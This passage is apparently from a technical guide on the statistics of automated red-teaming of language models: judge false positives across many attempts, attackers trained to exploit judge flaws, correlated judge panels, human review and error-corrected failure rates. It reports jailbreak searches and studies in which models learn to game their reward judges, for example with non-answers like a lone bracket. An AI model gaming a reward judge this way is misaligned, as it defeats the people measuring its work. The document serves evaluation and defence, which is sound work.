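If a team makes N attempts at a request and reports a break as soon as the judge flags one answer, the chance of a report is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose the cooking assistant never gives out the recipe, so p is 0 and q equals e. With a false positive rate of 0.001 and 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one reported break is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. It is 9.5% with 100 attempts and over 99.99% with 10,000.

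To keep the chance of any false positive below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the judge would need a false positive rate of about one in 19,500. Few teams could afford to show this with 95% confidence, because people would have to label about 58,000 harmless answers and the judge would have to flag none of them.

Although the share of flags that are false doesn't depend on N for any one request, it does across a set of requests, because the requests that really work tend to succeed early. For example, a team might test 100 requests, half of which produce a leak 5% of the time and half of which never do. The judge has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.001, and the team stops testing each request at its first flag.

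| Attempts allowed per request | Requests reported as broken | Of these, first flag is false | Requests that would really leak at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 | 54 | 6 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 33 | 50 |

Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds 28 reported breaks, and nearly all of them are false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves more generally that, for mathematics problems, the later the first accepted answer comes, the more likely it is to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds a similar pattern in programs checked by unit tests. Once wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was finite even when computing was free, and often very low. In red-teaming, a false flag may take only a few minutes to review, so more attempts can be worthwhile if someone reviews the flags.

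In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N fell from the best attack to the worst after correction for false flags. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. In the example of the assistant that never leaks, requiring three flags in 1,000 attempts reduces the chance of a false report from 63% to 8%. A request that leaks 5% of the time would produce about 46 flags, so this rule would almost never miss it.

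### When the errors cluster

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Real errors often depend on the request. Suppose the false positive rate averages 0.001, but all the false positives come from one request in ten, where the rate is 0.01. After 1,000 attempts at each request, the judge would report false breaks on about 10% of requests instead of 63%. But it would flag each of those requests about ten times, so requiring three flags would hardly help. Running the test again would produce false breaks on the same requests.

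*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) provides a check on real data. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on a small Qwen model, producing four million answers. Two judges, the open safety classifier Granite Guardian and HarmBench's classifier, labelled every answer. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand in a blind audit and set aside 37 that he was unsure about.

| Judges' verdicts | Answers | Harmful, of those labelled by hand |
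|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite flags, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite flags, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench flags | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither flags | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

On the 20 requests that were hardest to break, 95 of the 97 flags that only Granite raised were false. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one false break about three-quarters of the time. A statistical fit that assumed the same false positive rate for all requests estimated it at only 0.3%. The hand labels imply an average of about 4% across all harmless answers, so no single rate describes this judge well.

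Granite flagged at least one success for each of the 400 requests. HarmBench's classifier flagged none for five of them, and requiring both judges to agree left 39 without a success. Biroli estimates that 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's were correct.

Even 39 may be too high or too low. In the sample of 96 answers that both judges had passed, three were harmful. At that rate, the judges would have missed about 119,000 harmful answers in total, compared with about 29,000 harmful ones among all the answers they flagged. That estimate is very rough because it rests on three answers, but some of the 39 requests may have worked without either judge flagging the harmful answer.

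False flags don't account for all the success of repeated attempts. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its results for the judge's precision and still found repeated sampling much more effective than a single attempt. Most of its successful runs contained several harmful answers, so their success rarely depended on one flag. False flags are the biggest problem for requests that the target almost always handles safely, where a reported break would also be most interesting.

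### How an attacker learns the judge's errors

An attacker that trains on the judge's scores doesn't have to wait for lucky errors, because it can learn to cause them. In the training loop that Liu and colleagues built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, each attack competes with 11 others written for the same goal. Its weight in training is

(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.1)

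If 11 of 12 attacks fail and earn 0, and the judge wrongly gives the other a reward of 1, that attack gets a weight of about 2.4. If six of the 12 had earned a 1, each of those six would have a weight of only about 0.8. A false success therefore has the most influence when real successes are rare, as they are against a well-defended model.

A judge usually has several flaws, and the attacker won't necessarily find the worst one first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this by training a small model on mathematics problems with a language model as the only judge. They already knew that some judges accepted non-answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each kind of non-answer by how often the judge accepted it.

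In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's false positive rate alone would have predicted the right flaw in only six. Exploitation began after the model had collected 234 to 804 rewards for the flaw, and it happened only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare. The model hardly ever produced these non-answers naturally, so Lyu and colleagues had added them to its earlier training data. The experiment is good evidence about which flaw the model exploits first, but not about how often exploitation would happen without the added data.

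A red-teaming team can estimate the same product by running the untrained attacker and counting the false flags of each kind. Suppose the cooking company makes 1,000 trial attacks. The assistant gives 100 refusals that repeat the words "chocolate cake recipe", and the judge wrongly flags half of them. The assistant also gives two harmless answers in verse, and the judge flags both. The judge's error rate is higher on verse, but the refusals produce 50 false flags and the verse only two, so the company should fix the judge's errors on refusals first.

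It should then repeat the trial. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first, and the model began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 training steps later than before.

The vague requests for security scripts from NVIDIA's attacker and the toxic text in the CREAK control probably arose in this way.

Random errors do less harm, because the attacker has no pattern to learn. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises them by the judge's recall minus its false positive rate. If the difference is positive, training can still work, though more slowly. At zero, the scores carry no information about success. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies, mostly of mathematics and code, and also concluded that random errors mainly slowed learning. False positives that the model could learn to trigger caused learning to stall or collapse,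 sometimes even when they were rare at first. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that judges with random errors worked better in training than realistic judges of similar accuracy.

### The checks in the bank's training loop

The bank's loop includes several checks to keep false successes out of training. The simplest handles broken measurements. If the target returns an empty answer, or the program can't read the scorer's output, the loop records full compliance with the policy, meaning the attack failed, so that a crash can't earn a reward. It then leaves the attempt out of the training update, so that the attacker doesn't learn to avoid a wording just because it coincided with an outage.

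The loop also checks that the attack itself is valid. In one task, the attacker must write a text that contains a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, but that a detector fails to flag. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector hasn't missed anything, so the loop gives no credit. Liu and colleagues compared ways of checking this on 800 examples written by the attacker. An earlier language-model check wrongly found the information in 13.5% of the examples that lacked it. Jev, a commercial model built for this kind of decision, did so in 2.5%. Jev also overlooked the information in 3% of the examples that contained it, which would deny the attacker a reward it had earned.

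The remaining check is whether the answer broke the intended policy. The scorer receives the goal and its success criterion, and should reject a break of any other policy. Claude Opus 4.8 did this scoring and still made mistakes. Liu and colleagues found 274 breaks that Opus had credited even though its own explanation suggested the answer had failed in some other way. One of the researchers read each case and confirmed that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of these cases (81%).

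That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many real breaks Jev would also reject. On a wider set of recorded answers, Jev accepted only 66.5% of the breaks Opus had credited. Some of those it rejected may have been further mistakes by Opus, but nobody checked them against human labels.

Agreement with Opus is a poor substitute for those labels. After training on Opus's labels, another model, Laya, agreed with Opus on 92.3% of held-out answers, compared with 80.3% for Jev. But Laya may have learned Opus's mistakes along with its correct judgments, and Liu and colleagues did not test it on the 274 cases.

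The 274 cases also can't show how common wrong credit is, because the researchers selected them for their suspicious explanations and only one person reviewed them. The researchers didn't train an attacker with Jev in place of Opus, so it's unclear whether better scoring would have led to better attacks. It might have, because the loop moves on to vaguer goals as the attacker collects wins, and false wins could make it move on too early. Liu and colleagues also warn that the loop may keep generating goals that earn credit for the wrong reason.

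### Why several judges may not help

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether requiring several judges to agree avoids these errors. It used grade-school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. A small Qwen model answered the questions, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

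Zhou then trained the model against a panel of three judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% before training to 73% after it, while the model got no better at mathematics. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%.

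Zhou proves that this can happen whenever all the judges respond to the same signal, such as how plausible an answer looks. Suppose 10% of the cooking assistant's harmless answers look like recipes. Each of three judges flags 80% of these and 1% of the rest, so each has a false positive rate of 8.9%. If their errors were independent, all three would flag only 0.07% of harmless answers. Instead, they all flag about 5%, because the same answers mislead all of them. If the attacker then learns to elicit only answers that look like recipes, the panel's false positive rate rises to 51%. Adding a fourth judge with the same weakness would only lower it to 41%.

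Judges often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models gave only about as much information as two independent ones would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Asking one judge several times and taking the majority vote can make the results worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of the wrong answers are each accepted on three calls out of four, and the other 40% on one call in 20. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, but a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%, because it accepts every answer that the judge accepts on most calls.

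There are good reasons not to apply Zhou's percentages directly to red-teaming. Mathematics problems have one correct answer, and Zhou prevented the model from reasoning so that its accuracy would stay low. When the model could reason, it got most answers right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller. The model also wrote the text that the judges read. In red-teaming, the attacker writes only the input and the target writes the answer, so the attacker has less control over what the judge reads. It can still learn which inputs lead to misleading answers. A search can also exploit a judge's errors without training. When Zhou picked the program that a judge rated highest out of 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

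When Zhou told the judge to write its own solution before comparing it with the model's, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%. This method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In the programming test, the smallest judge did slightly worse with it because most of its own solutions were wrong.

The cooking company could try something similar by having its judge list what a working recipe must contain before reading the assistant's answer. Zhou did not test this on harmful content. For truly dangerous requests, a judge might refuse to write such a list or get it wrong, and a team may not want the list to exist.

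### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it offers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out judge | Shows when only the training judge's scores are rising | Both judges may make the same errors |
| Graded scores | Let the attacker learn from partial successes | The attacker can learn flaws in the scale |
| Deterministic check | Removes known errors at little cost | It covers only what code can recognise |
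| Fresh human labels | Measure how many current flags are false | Small samples miss rare problems |
| Early stopping | Limits how long the attacker can exploit an error | The decline may show up late or by chance |

A held-out judge scores some of the answers but has no influence on training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) used one while training a model to answer medical questions. GPT-4o mini was the training judge, and every 20 steps the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded a separate set of answers. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, so using it for every answer in training would have been expensive.

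Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution with an attacker in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. They named reward exploitation as a risk, and used a separate judge and human checks to test the trained attacker. Zhou's result shows why the human checks are needed. If the held-out judge disagrees with the training judge, the team knows something has changed, but agreement may only mean that the attacker has fooled both. The team also shouldn't use the held-out judge to choose between attacks during the search, because the search would then optimise against it too.

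Graded scores solve a different problem, which is that the attacker learns nothing when all 12 attacks on a goal fail and earn exactly 0. A graded scale lets it tell a flat refusal from a partial answer, but Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the score measures a real break. The scale may also let the attacker learn from judge errors too small to cross the threshold for success.

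Yang and colleagues tried to make a graded score harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each step. On science questions, the held-out judge's average score late in training was 57% with this change and 50% without it. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change, so the method reduced the exploitation but didn't stop it.

Deterministic checks work well when the team can define exactly what counts as a successful attack. The bank uses text matching to detect leaks of a hidden prompt, so a phrase that merely sounds like a leak earns no reward. The cooking company could have a program reject any flagged answer that contains no quantities. That would remove the refusals from its false flags, though an attacker might then learn to elicit refusals that mention quantities.

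Retraining the judge on its known mistakes has the same limit. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which retraining cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42. A new search then found other text that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

Of these remedies, only human labels measure the judge's errors directly, but replacing the judge with people often enough to control training takes many labels. Gupta and Joshi report an arithmetic experiment in which a trusted check on every tenth step turned a stall into a delay. Preventing collapse required one on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the text that triggered the error. With the bank's 48 attacks per round, labelling every second round of a 50-round run would take 1,200 labels.

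Using the labels to monitor the search takes far fewer of them. The team could label 20 randomly chosen flagged answers at the start and after every ten rounds, for a total of 120 labels. A rise from four false flags to 12 would be hard to explain by chance, but a rise from four to seven could easily be chance. The labels also show which kinds of answer the judge wrongly flags, so the team can correct the judge's prompt or add a check before training continues.

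The team can use the same labels to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that ends a training run after several consecutive declines on an outside evaluation and keeps the best earlier version of the model. The team can't use the reward itself as that evaluation, since it may keep rising as the attacker exploits the judge.

For red-teaming, a suitable measure is the estimated number of real breaks per round. The share of flags that are real could be misleading on its own. If 8 of 10 flags are real in one round and 20 of 40 are real in a later round, the share has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the attacker is finding more failures. Small samples can also trigger the rule by accident. Even if nothing has changed, four independent estimates will be in descending order about one time in 24, so the team should label a larger sample before ending the run. If the decline is real,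 the team can go back to the best earlier attacker, correct the judge and continue from there.

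## Confirming which finds are real

In the earlier example, the cooking company's search flagged 110 answers, only about ten of which contained the recipe. One person can read a list that short. A larger search might flag 10,000 answers, and the company would then need a faster way to narrow the list.

A team can first group the duplicates, then rerun the remaining inputs, have a different judge label the saved answers, and give people a ranked sample to read. The team also records the cases it can't settle. All of this depends on saving each flagged answer with its input and the target's version and settings, because the target may never produce that exact answer again.

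### Removing duplicates

A search that learns from its successes will produce many versions of the same find. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary instructions that lead computer-use agents, models that operate a user's computer, to do damage. For example, a vague request to clean up some files might lead the agent to delete far too much. An automated analysis sorted the 437 successful instructions for Claude 4.5 Haiku into 99 categories and then 29 clusters, and 29 is probably closer to the number of problems a developer would have to fix.

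The team should group flagged answers by how the failure happens, since two differently worded requests for a translated recipe may expose the same weakness. It should also check more than one answer from each group. If half the flags in a group are false, a team that checks one answer at random will dismiss the group half the time. If it checks three, the chance that all three flags are false is about one in eight.

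### Running each input again

Most deployed models generate text partly at random, so an input that produced the recipe once may not do so again. The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran each of 384 attacks 50 times to estimate its chance of success. Most attacks had success rates near zero, while a smaller group worked much more often. Trying each attack once would have given about the same average but mixed up the two groups, because a weak attack sometimes succeeds and a strong one sometimes fails. For example, an average of 10% could mean that every attack works one time in ten, or that a tenth of the attacks work every time.

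GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers, so the rates include whatever errors it makes as a judge. Fifty runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about any one attack. An attack that fails all 50 times could still have an elicitation probability of almost 6%.

When a rerun gives a different result, the cause may be the target, the attack or the grader. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) separated some of these causes. Results from whole searches repeated with different random seeds correlated at 0.62, where 1 means the same requests succeeded each time. When the same saved answers were graded twice, the grades correlated at 0.93. Most of the variation therefore came from the search rather than the grader, although a consistent grader can still be wrong.

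### Why a failed rerun doesn't disprove a find

Confirming a find requires reading the saved answer to see whether it was harmful, and rerunning the input to see how often it produces harmful answers. Only reruns can measure that frequency, but a team that drops every find it can't reproduce is also using them to decide whether the saved answer was harmful.

The table shows how often a real failure would pass four possible rules, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

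| Elicitation probability | Works on one rerun | At least 5 of 10 | At least 1 of 10 | At least 1 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 5% | under 0.01% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | under 0.01% | 10% | 39% |

Searches tend to collect failures from the bottom of this table. If the company tries 1,000 inputs once each, and each has a 1% chance of producing the recipe, it will find about ten leaks. If it reruns each of those ten inputs once, there is a 90% chance that none will leak. The company would then discard ten real leaks and conclude that its assistant was safe, although it leaks once in every hundred such requests.

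*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested Llama 2 on 50 harmful requests with no attack applied. The researchers first sent each request once, and none of their three judges counted any answer as a success. They then sent each request 100 times. A Qwen3 judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal manual reading put the figure at about 42%. Checking only for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because some answers were incoherent.

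More reruns need more checking because each one is another chance for a false positive. With a false positive rate of 1%, an input that never leaks has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 runs. The team should have another judge or a person check the flagged reruns before calling a failure reproducible.

A harmful saved answer should stay on the list with its rerun results beside it, such as "1 of 50". A failure with a low rate may justify several hundred more runs if it is severe.

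### What a second judge adds

On average, the first judge flagged 9.7 real leaks and 99.9 false ones, a precision of 9%. Suppose a second judge, whose errors are independent of the first's, keeps 90% of the real leaks and 5% of the false flags. Precision would rise to 64%. A third independent judge with the same error rates would raise it to 97%.

The calculation is simpler with odds, the number of real leaks per false flag. Each independent judge multiplies the odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Two judges raise the odds from about 0.097 to 1.75 and then to 31.5.

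If the judges tend to make the same errors, the later judges will accept most of the first judge's false flags. The right half of the table shows the results if each later judge accepts 90% of the false flags, the same share as for real leaks.

| Judges that agree | Real leaks kept | False flags, independent errors | Precision | False flags, shared errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 9.7 | 99.9 | 9% | 99.9 | 9% |
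| First and second | 8.7 | 5.0 | 64% | 89.9 | 9% |
| All three | 7.9 | 0.2 | 97% | 80.9 | 9% |

If the judges share the same errors, adding more of them removes as many real leaks as it would if their errors were independent, but doesn't improve precision. Real panels probably fall between these two cases, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests that they can be well short of independent. Suppose later judges repeat half of the first judge's false flags 90% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. Precision then rises to about 16% after the second judge, but the third adds less than one percentage point because nearly all the remaining false flags are the kind that later judges usually repeat.

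A person can check whether the two judges' errors are independent or shared by reading ten of the answers that the second judge confirms. If the errors are independent, the second judge would confirm about 14 answers, nine of them real leaks, so any ten would include at least five leaks. If the errors are shared, it would confirm about 99 answers, and ten of those would usually include no more than two leaks. The number of confirmed answers isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, because it could also be high if the first judge was nearly always right.

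The company can also use the sample to measure the second judge's false positive rate. A person would label 30 of the original 110 flags, of which about 27 would be false, and count how many of those 27 the second judge accepted. One or two would fit a false positive rate of 5%, while 24 would mean that the second judge was almost useless for filtering out false flags. A rate of 5% measured on ordinary answers can't replace this test, because the harmless answers that reach the second judge are ones the first judge mistakenly flagged.

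### Four votes out of five

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used repeated judging to confirm successful jailbreaks of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. During the search, a fast scorer's ratings determined only what the attack tried next and when it stopped. Franco then counted a flagged answer as a success only if at least four of five judges, which were versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek, labeled it harmful.

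This voting rule confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 flagged attempts (47%). The individual judges' figures set bounds on the number that other voting rules would have confirmed.

| Votes required | Share of flagged attempts confirmed |
|---|---|
| At least one | 66.5% or more |
| At least four | 47.0% |
| All five | 20.0% or less |

Gemini called only 20% of the attempts harmful, so at most 20% could have received a unanimous vote of "harmful". The panel confirmed 47% of the attempts, so at least 57% of the confirmed successes passed without Gemini's vote. In those cases all four of the other judges had to agree, so the four-out-of-five rule was often stricter than it sounds.

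An earlier version of the panel used three judges and required two votes, but one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of everything it judged, so a single vote from either of the others was enough. That panel confirmed 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5, compared with 1,315 and 620 for the current one. The judges and the rule both changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the stricter rule alone. A team should check how often each judge votes to confirm before choosing a voting rule.

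Franco argues that the panel's strictness doesn't distort comparisons between models, since the same five judges assessed all three. That is reasonable if the judges make the same mistakes on every model's answers, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied from one target to another. The panel also partly overlaps with the search, because Qwen models wrote the attacks and scored the answers during the search, and a different Qwen model is one of the five judges. However, an answer needed at least three votes from other vendors' models to pass.

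Both the scorer and the panel were language models, so these counts can't show how many of the 3,217 confirmed successes a person would accept, or how many of the 3,623 rejected ones were real. Franco kept each judge's verdict on every attempt, so anyone with that record could apply another voting rule without rerunning the judges.

### The Llama Scout case study

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) of the security company Dreadnode used one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi, both to write attacks and to judge the answers. Their agent plans and runs red-teaming from plain-language instructions. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, covering 68 harmful goals, and reported a success rate of about 85%. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* explains that the developers chose Kimi because more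 cautious models sometimes refuse to write attacks. That is a good reason to use Kimi as the attacker, but a different model could still have judged the saved answers.

The 85% success rate also counts some refusals as successes. It is the number of "findings", 573, divided by the 674 attacks. But the same results list only 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must be refusals. Exactly 152 findings are rated "low" severity, so the platform probably counted refusals with a low but non-zero score as findings. Without them, the success rate would be 62%, or 59.5% for full successes alone.

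That correction still relies on Kimi's labels. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated scorers can be biased, and their platform lets people reclassify a finding and then recalculates the totals. But they report no human check of these results, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 62%.

Using the attacker as a scorer doesn't always produce more false flags. In Franco's study, the attacker scored its own attempts in a campaign against Fable 5.1, and 93.8% of its flags survived the panel's review. For the same type of attack on the other two models, only 54% and 60% of a separate scorer's flags survived. However, the attacker and target also differed, and the survival rate doesn't show how many real successes the scorer missed. But the panel at least checked the attacker's judgement, which wasn't done for the Llama Scout results.

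### Sending finds to people

People should first review finds that are severe, that reproduce often or that the judges disagree on. But reviewing only the top of the ranking can't show how accurate the flags are overall, because those finds aren't typical. If the company has enough reviewer time for 60 answers, it might take 40 from the top of the ranking and 20 at random from the rest, then weight each group's results by its share of all finds.

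Jones and colleagues show how much human review can change a result. Three researchers voted on whether each of the automated evaluator's flags was right. They accepted a flag only if the evaluator had correctly described what the agent did, the harm, the user's intention and the agent's reasoning. They confirmed 79.5% of the flags they reviewed, but the share varied with the type of task. In one test on Claude 4.5 Opus, they confirmed about 61% of the flags for tasks in the operating system, which lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 56.7%. For tasks across several applications, they confirmed about 89%, and the rate fell from 90% to 80%.

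A high confirmation rate in one search may not carry over to another. In *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 120 answers that a majority of a three-judge panel had flagged, and confirmed 94.2% of them. The answers came from two models on which the attack had reportedly worked for more than 96% of requests. In a search where attacks succeed less often, a much smaller share of the answers flagged by the same panel could be real finds.

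Some answers will remain disputed. If the assistant gives a recipe for a chocolate traybake, one reader might call it a cake and another a brownie, which the company's rule excludes. The record should contain the answer, each person's label and reason, the judges' verdicts and the version of the rule they applied. The company can then report, for example, 12 confirmed leaks and three disputed ones, and recheck the disputed ones if it changes the rule.

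### Looking for harm among the unflagged answers

All of these steps start from flagged answers, so they can remove false finds but can't recover harm that the first judge missed. Jones and colleagues also had people check 50 randomly chosen runs that their evaluator had not flagged, and 49 were harmless. They call the resulting 98% a true negative rate, but it is the share of unflagged runs that were harmless, which is weak evidence about recall. If 2% of 10,000 unflagged answers were harmful, the judge would have missed 200. One harmful run in 50 gives a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 10.6% for the share of unflagged runs that are harmful.

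Reading unflagged answers at random is slow when harm is rare. If the judge gives a score, the team can read more of the answers that scored just below the threshold for flagging. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used this method to check a model that searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. It sampled 100 reports that the model had scored above 0.95, only 25 scored below 0.30, and a disproportionately large number from the uncertain range in between. The study then scaled each group back up, as in the earlier audit example.

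Suppose a later search by the cooking company leaves 9,900 unflagged answers, and the company can pay for someone to read 300 of them.

| Judge's score | Unflagged answers | Read | Harmful | Each read answer represents | Estimated harmful total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 300 | 100 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Far below the cutoff | 9,600 | 200 | 1 | 48 | 48 |

The reader finds 11 missed leaks, while a simple random sample of 300 would contain only two or three if the estimated totals were right. The team can also use these leaks as new examples for correcting the judge and as new seeds for the next search.

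The estimated total of 78 is much less certain. More than half of it comes from one harmful answer in the sample of 200, and if the reader had drawn a harmless one instead, the estimate would have been 30. Even if all 200 had been harmless, the group they came from could still have contained about 140 harmful answers.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) reports this problem with classifiers meant to filter out text in which somebody is injured. The final classifier's estimated failure rate was about one in 45,000. According to the paper, the sample had probably missed a few failures that would each have counted heavily, and the real rate could be substantially higher.

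The sample also needs to cover different parts of the search. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checked one of its judges by drawing up to seven cases from each combination of setting, method and verdict, so people saw the judge's rejections as well as its acceptances. A red-teaming team could draw cases from each combination of attack, harm category and verdict. It should look especially closely at unflagged answers to inputs that resemble confirmed finds. For example, if translation has produced one real leak, the judge may have missed others in the same language.

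## Estimating the failure rate when the judge makes mistakes

Confirming finds gives the cooking company a list of real leaks, but its managers may also want to know how often the assistant leaks the recipe. The judge's flagged rate isn't a reliable measure of this, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed leaks. If the company has measured how often the judge makes each kind of error, it can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate.

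### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction starts from the earlier formula for the flagged share, with the base rate written as the true rate:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Grouping the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true rate

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

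Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the first cooking example, the judge flagged about 1.1% of answers, although only 0.1% were leaks. Given the judge's recall of 0.97 and false positive rate of 0.01, the correction gives (0.01096 − 0.01) / 0.96 = 0.001, the true leak rate.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. The smaller it is, the more the division magnifies any error in the numerator.

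The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones, although those rates often shift between attacks and models. The labelled set doesn't need to have the same share of harmful answers as the new set, so a team can add harmful examples to measure the judge's recall, which is useful when a random sample would contain hardly any.

### What multiplying by precision leaves out

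A common shortcut is to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used it to re-rank attacks, and Gao recommends reporting the result beside the raw ASR. The product is the share of answers that are both flagged and harmful. It removes the false alarms but still leaves out the harm that the judge missed. Dividing by recall restores it:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

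Gao notes that correcting for precision doesn't fix low recall. These percentages, calculated from Gao's figures for four judges on the same 596 answers, show how large the remaining error can be.

| Judge | Flagged | Multiplied by precision | Then divided by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 52.9% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36.2% | 29.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 7.9% | 45.3% |
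| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 45.3% |

The shortcut works well for HarmBench's classifier, which misses few harmful answers. For the two Qwen judges, it slightly lowers a figure that was already far too low. The last column is exact only because precision and recall came from the same answers as the flagged rate. On new answers, the team would have to measure precision again, since it changes with the base rate.

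The shortcut is harder to apply when a study counts a request as broken if any answer is harmful. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) estimates precision from up to 100 flagged answers per attack and uses it to correct the share of requests broken. A request with no flagged answers counts as unbroken, so harm the judge missed in those requests is not counted. One attack produced only 65 flagged answers, and people read them all, which reduced its ASR from 0.367 to 0.117.

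The paper also notes that uncertainty about precision pushes this kind of estimate down. Suppose a request has ten flagged answers, each with an independent 20% chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If small samples put precision at 10% half the time and 30% the other half, the precision estimates average the correct 20%, but the resulting estimates of that chance are 65% and 97%, which average only 81%.

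### A 1.25% estimate that could be zero

Suppose the judge flags 6% of the assistant's answers. The company has estimated its recall as 0.85 and its specificity, the share of harmless answers it correctly passes, as 0.95. The false positive rate is therefore 0.05, and the corrected rate is

(0.06 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 1.25%

The specificity was estimated from 200 harmless examples, ten of which the judge wrongly flagged. With 190 of 200 correct, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.92 to 0.98.

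| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | (0.06 − 0.08) / (0.85 − 0.08) | −2.6% |
| 0.95 | (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) | 1.25% |
| 0.98 | (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02) | 4.8% |

A failure rate can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that false alarms alone could account for all the flags. The company should report that the rate is somewhere between zero and about 4.8%. Reporting "1.25%" would overstate the precision of the estimate, and rounding a negative estimate up to "0%" would be worse.

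Errors in recall matter much less here. The estimate would be 1.4% if recall were 0.75 and 1.1% if it were 0.95. At a true rate of 1.25%, there are 79 harmless answers for every harmful one, so an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate moves the estimate 79 times as far as the same error in recall.

People would need to label about 11,000 harmless answers to bring the estimate within half a percentage point, even if the recall and flagged rate were known exactly. The company could instead use its 200 labels on a random sample of the flagged answers, of which about 35 should be real leaks. Multiplying the flagged rate by this precision (35/200) and dividing by recall gives 1.25% again, now with an interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.6%.

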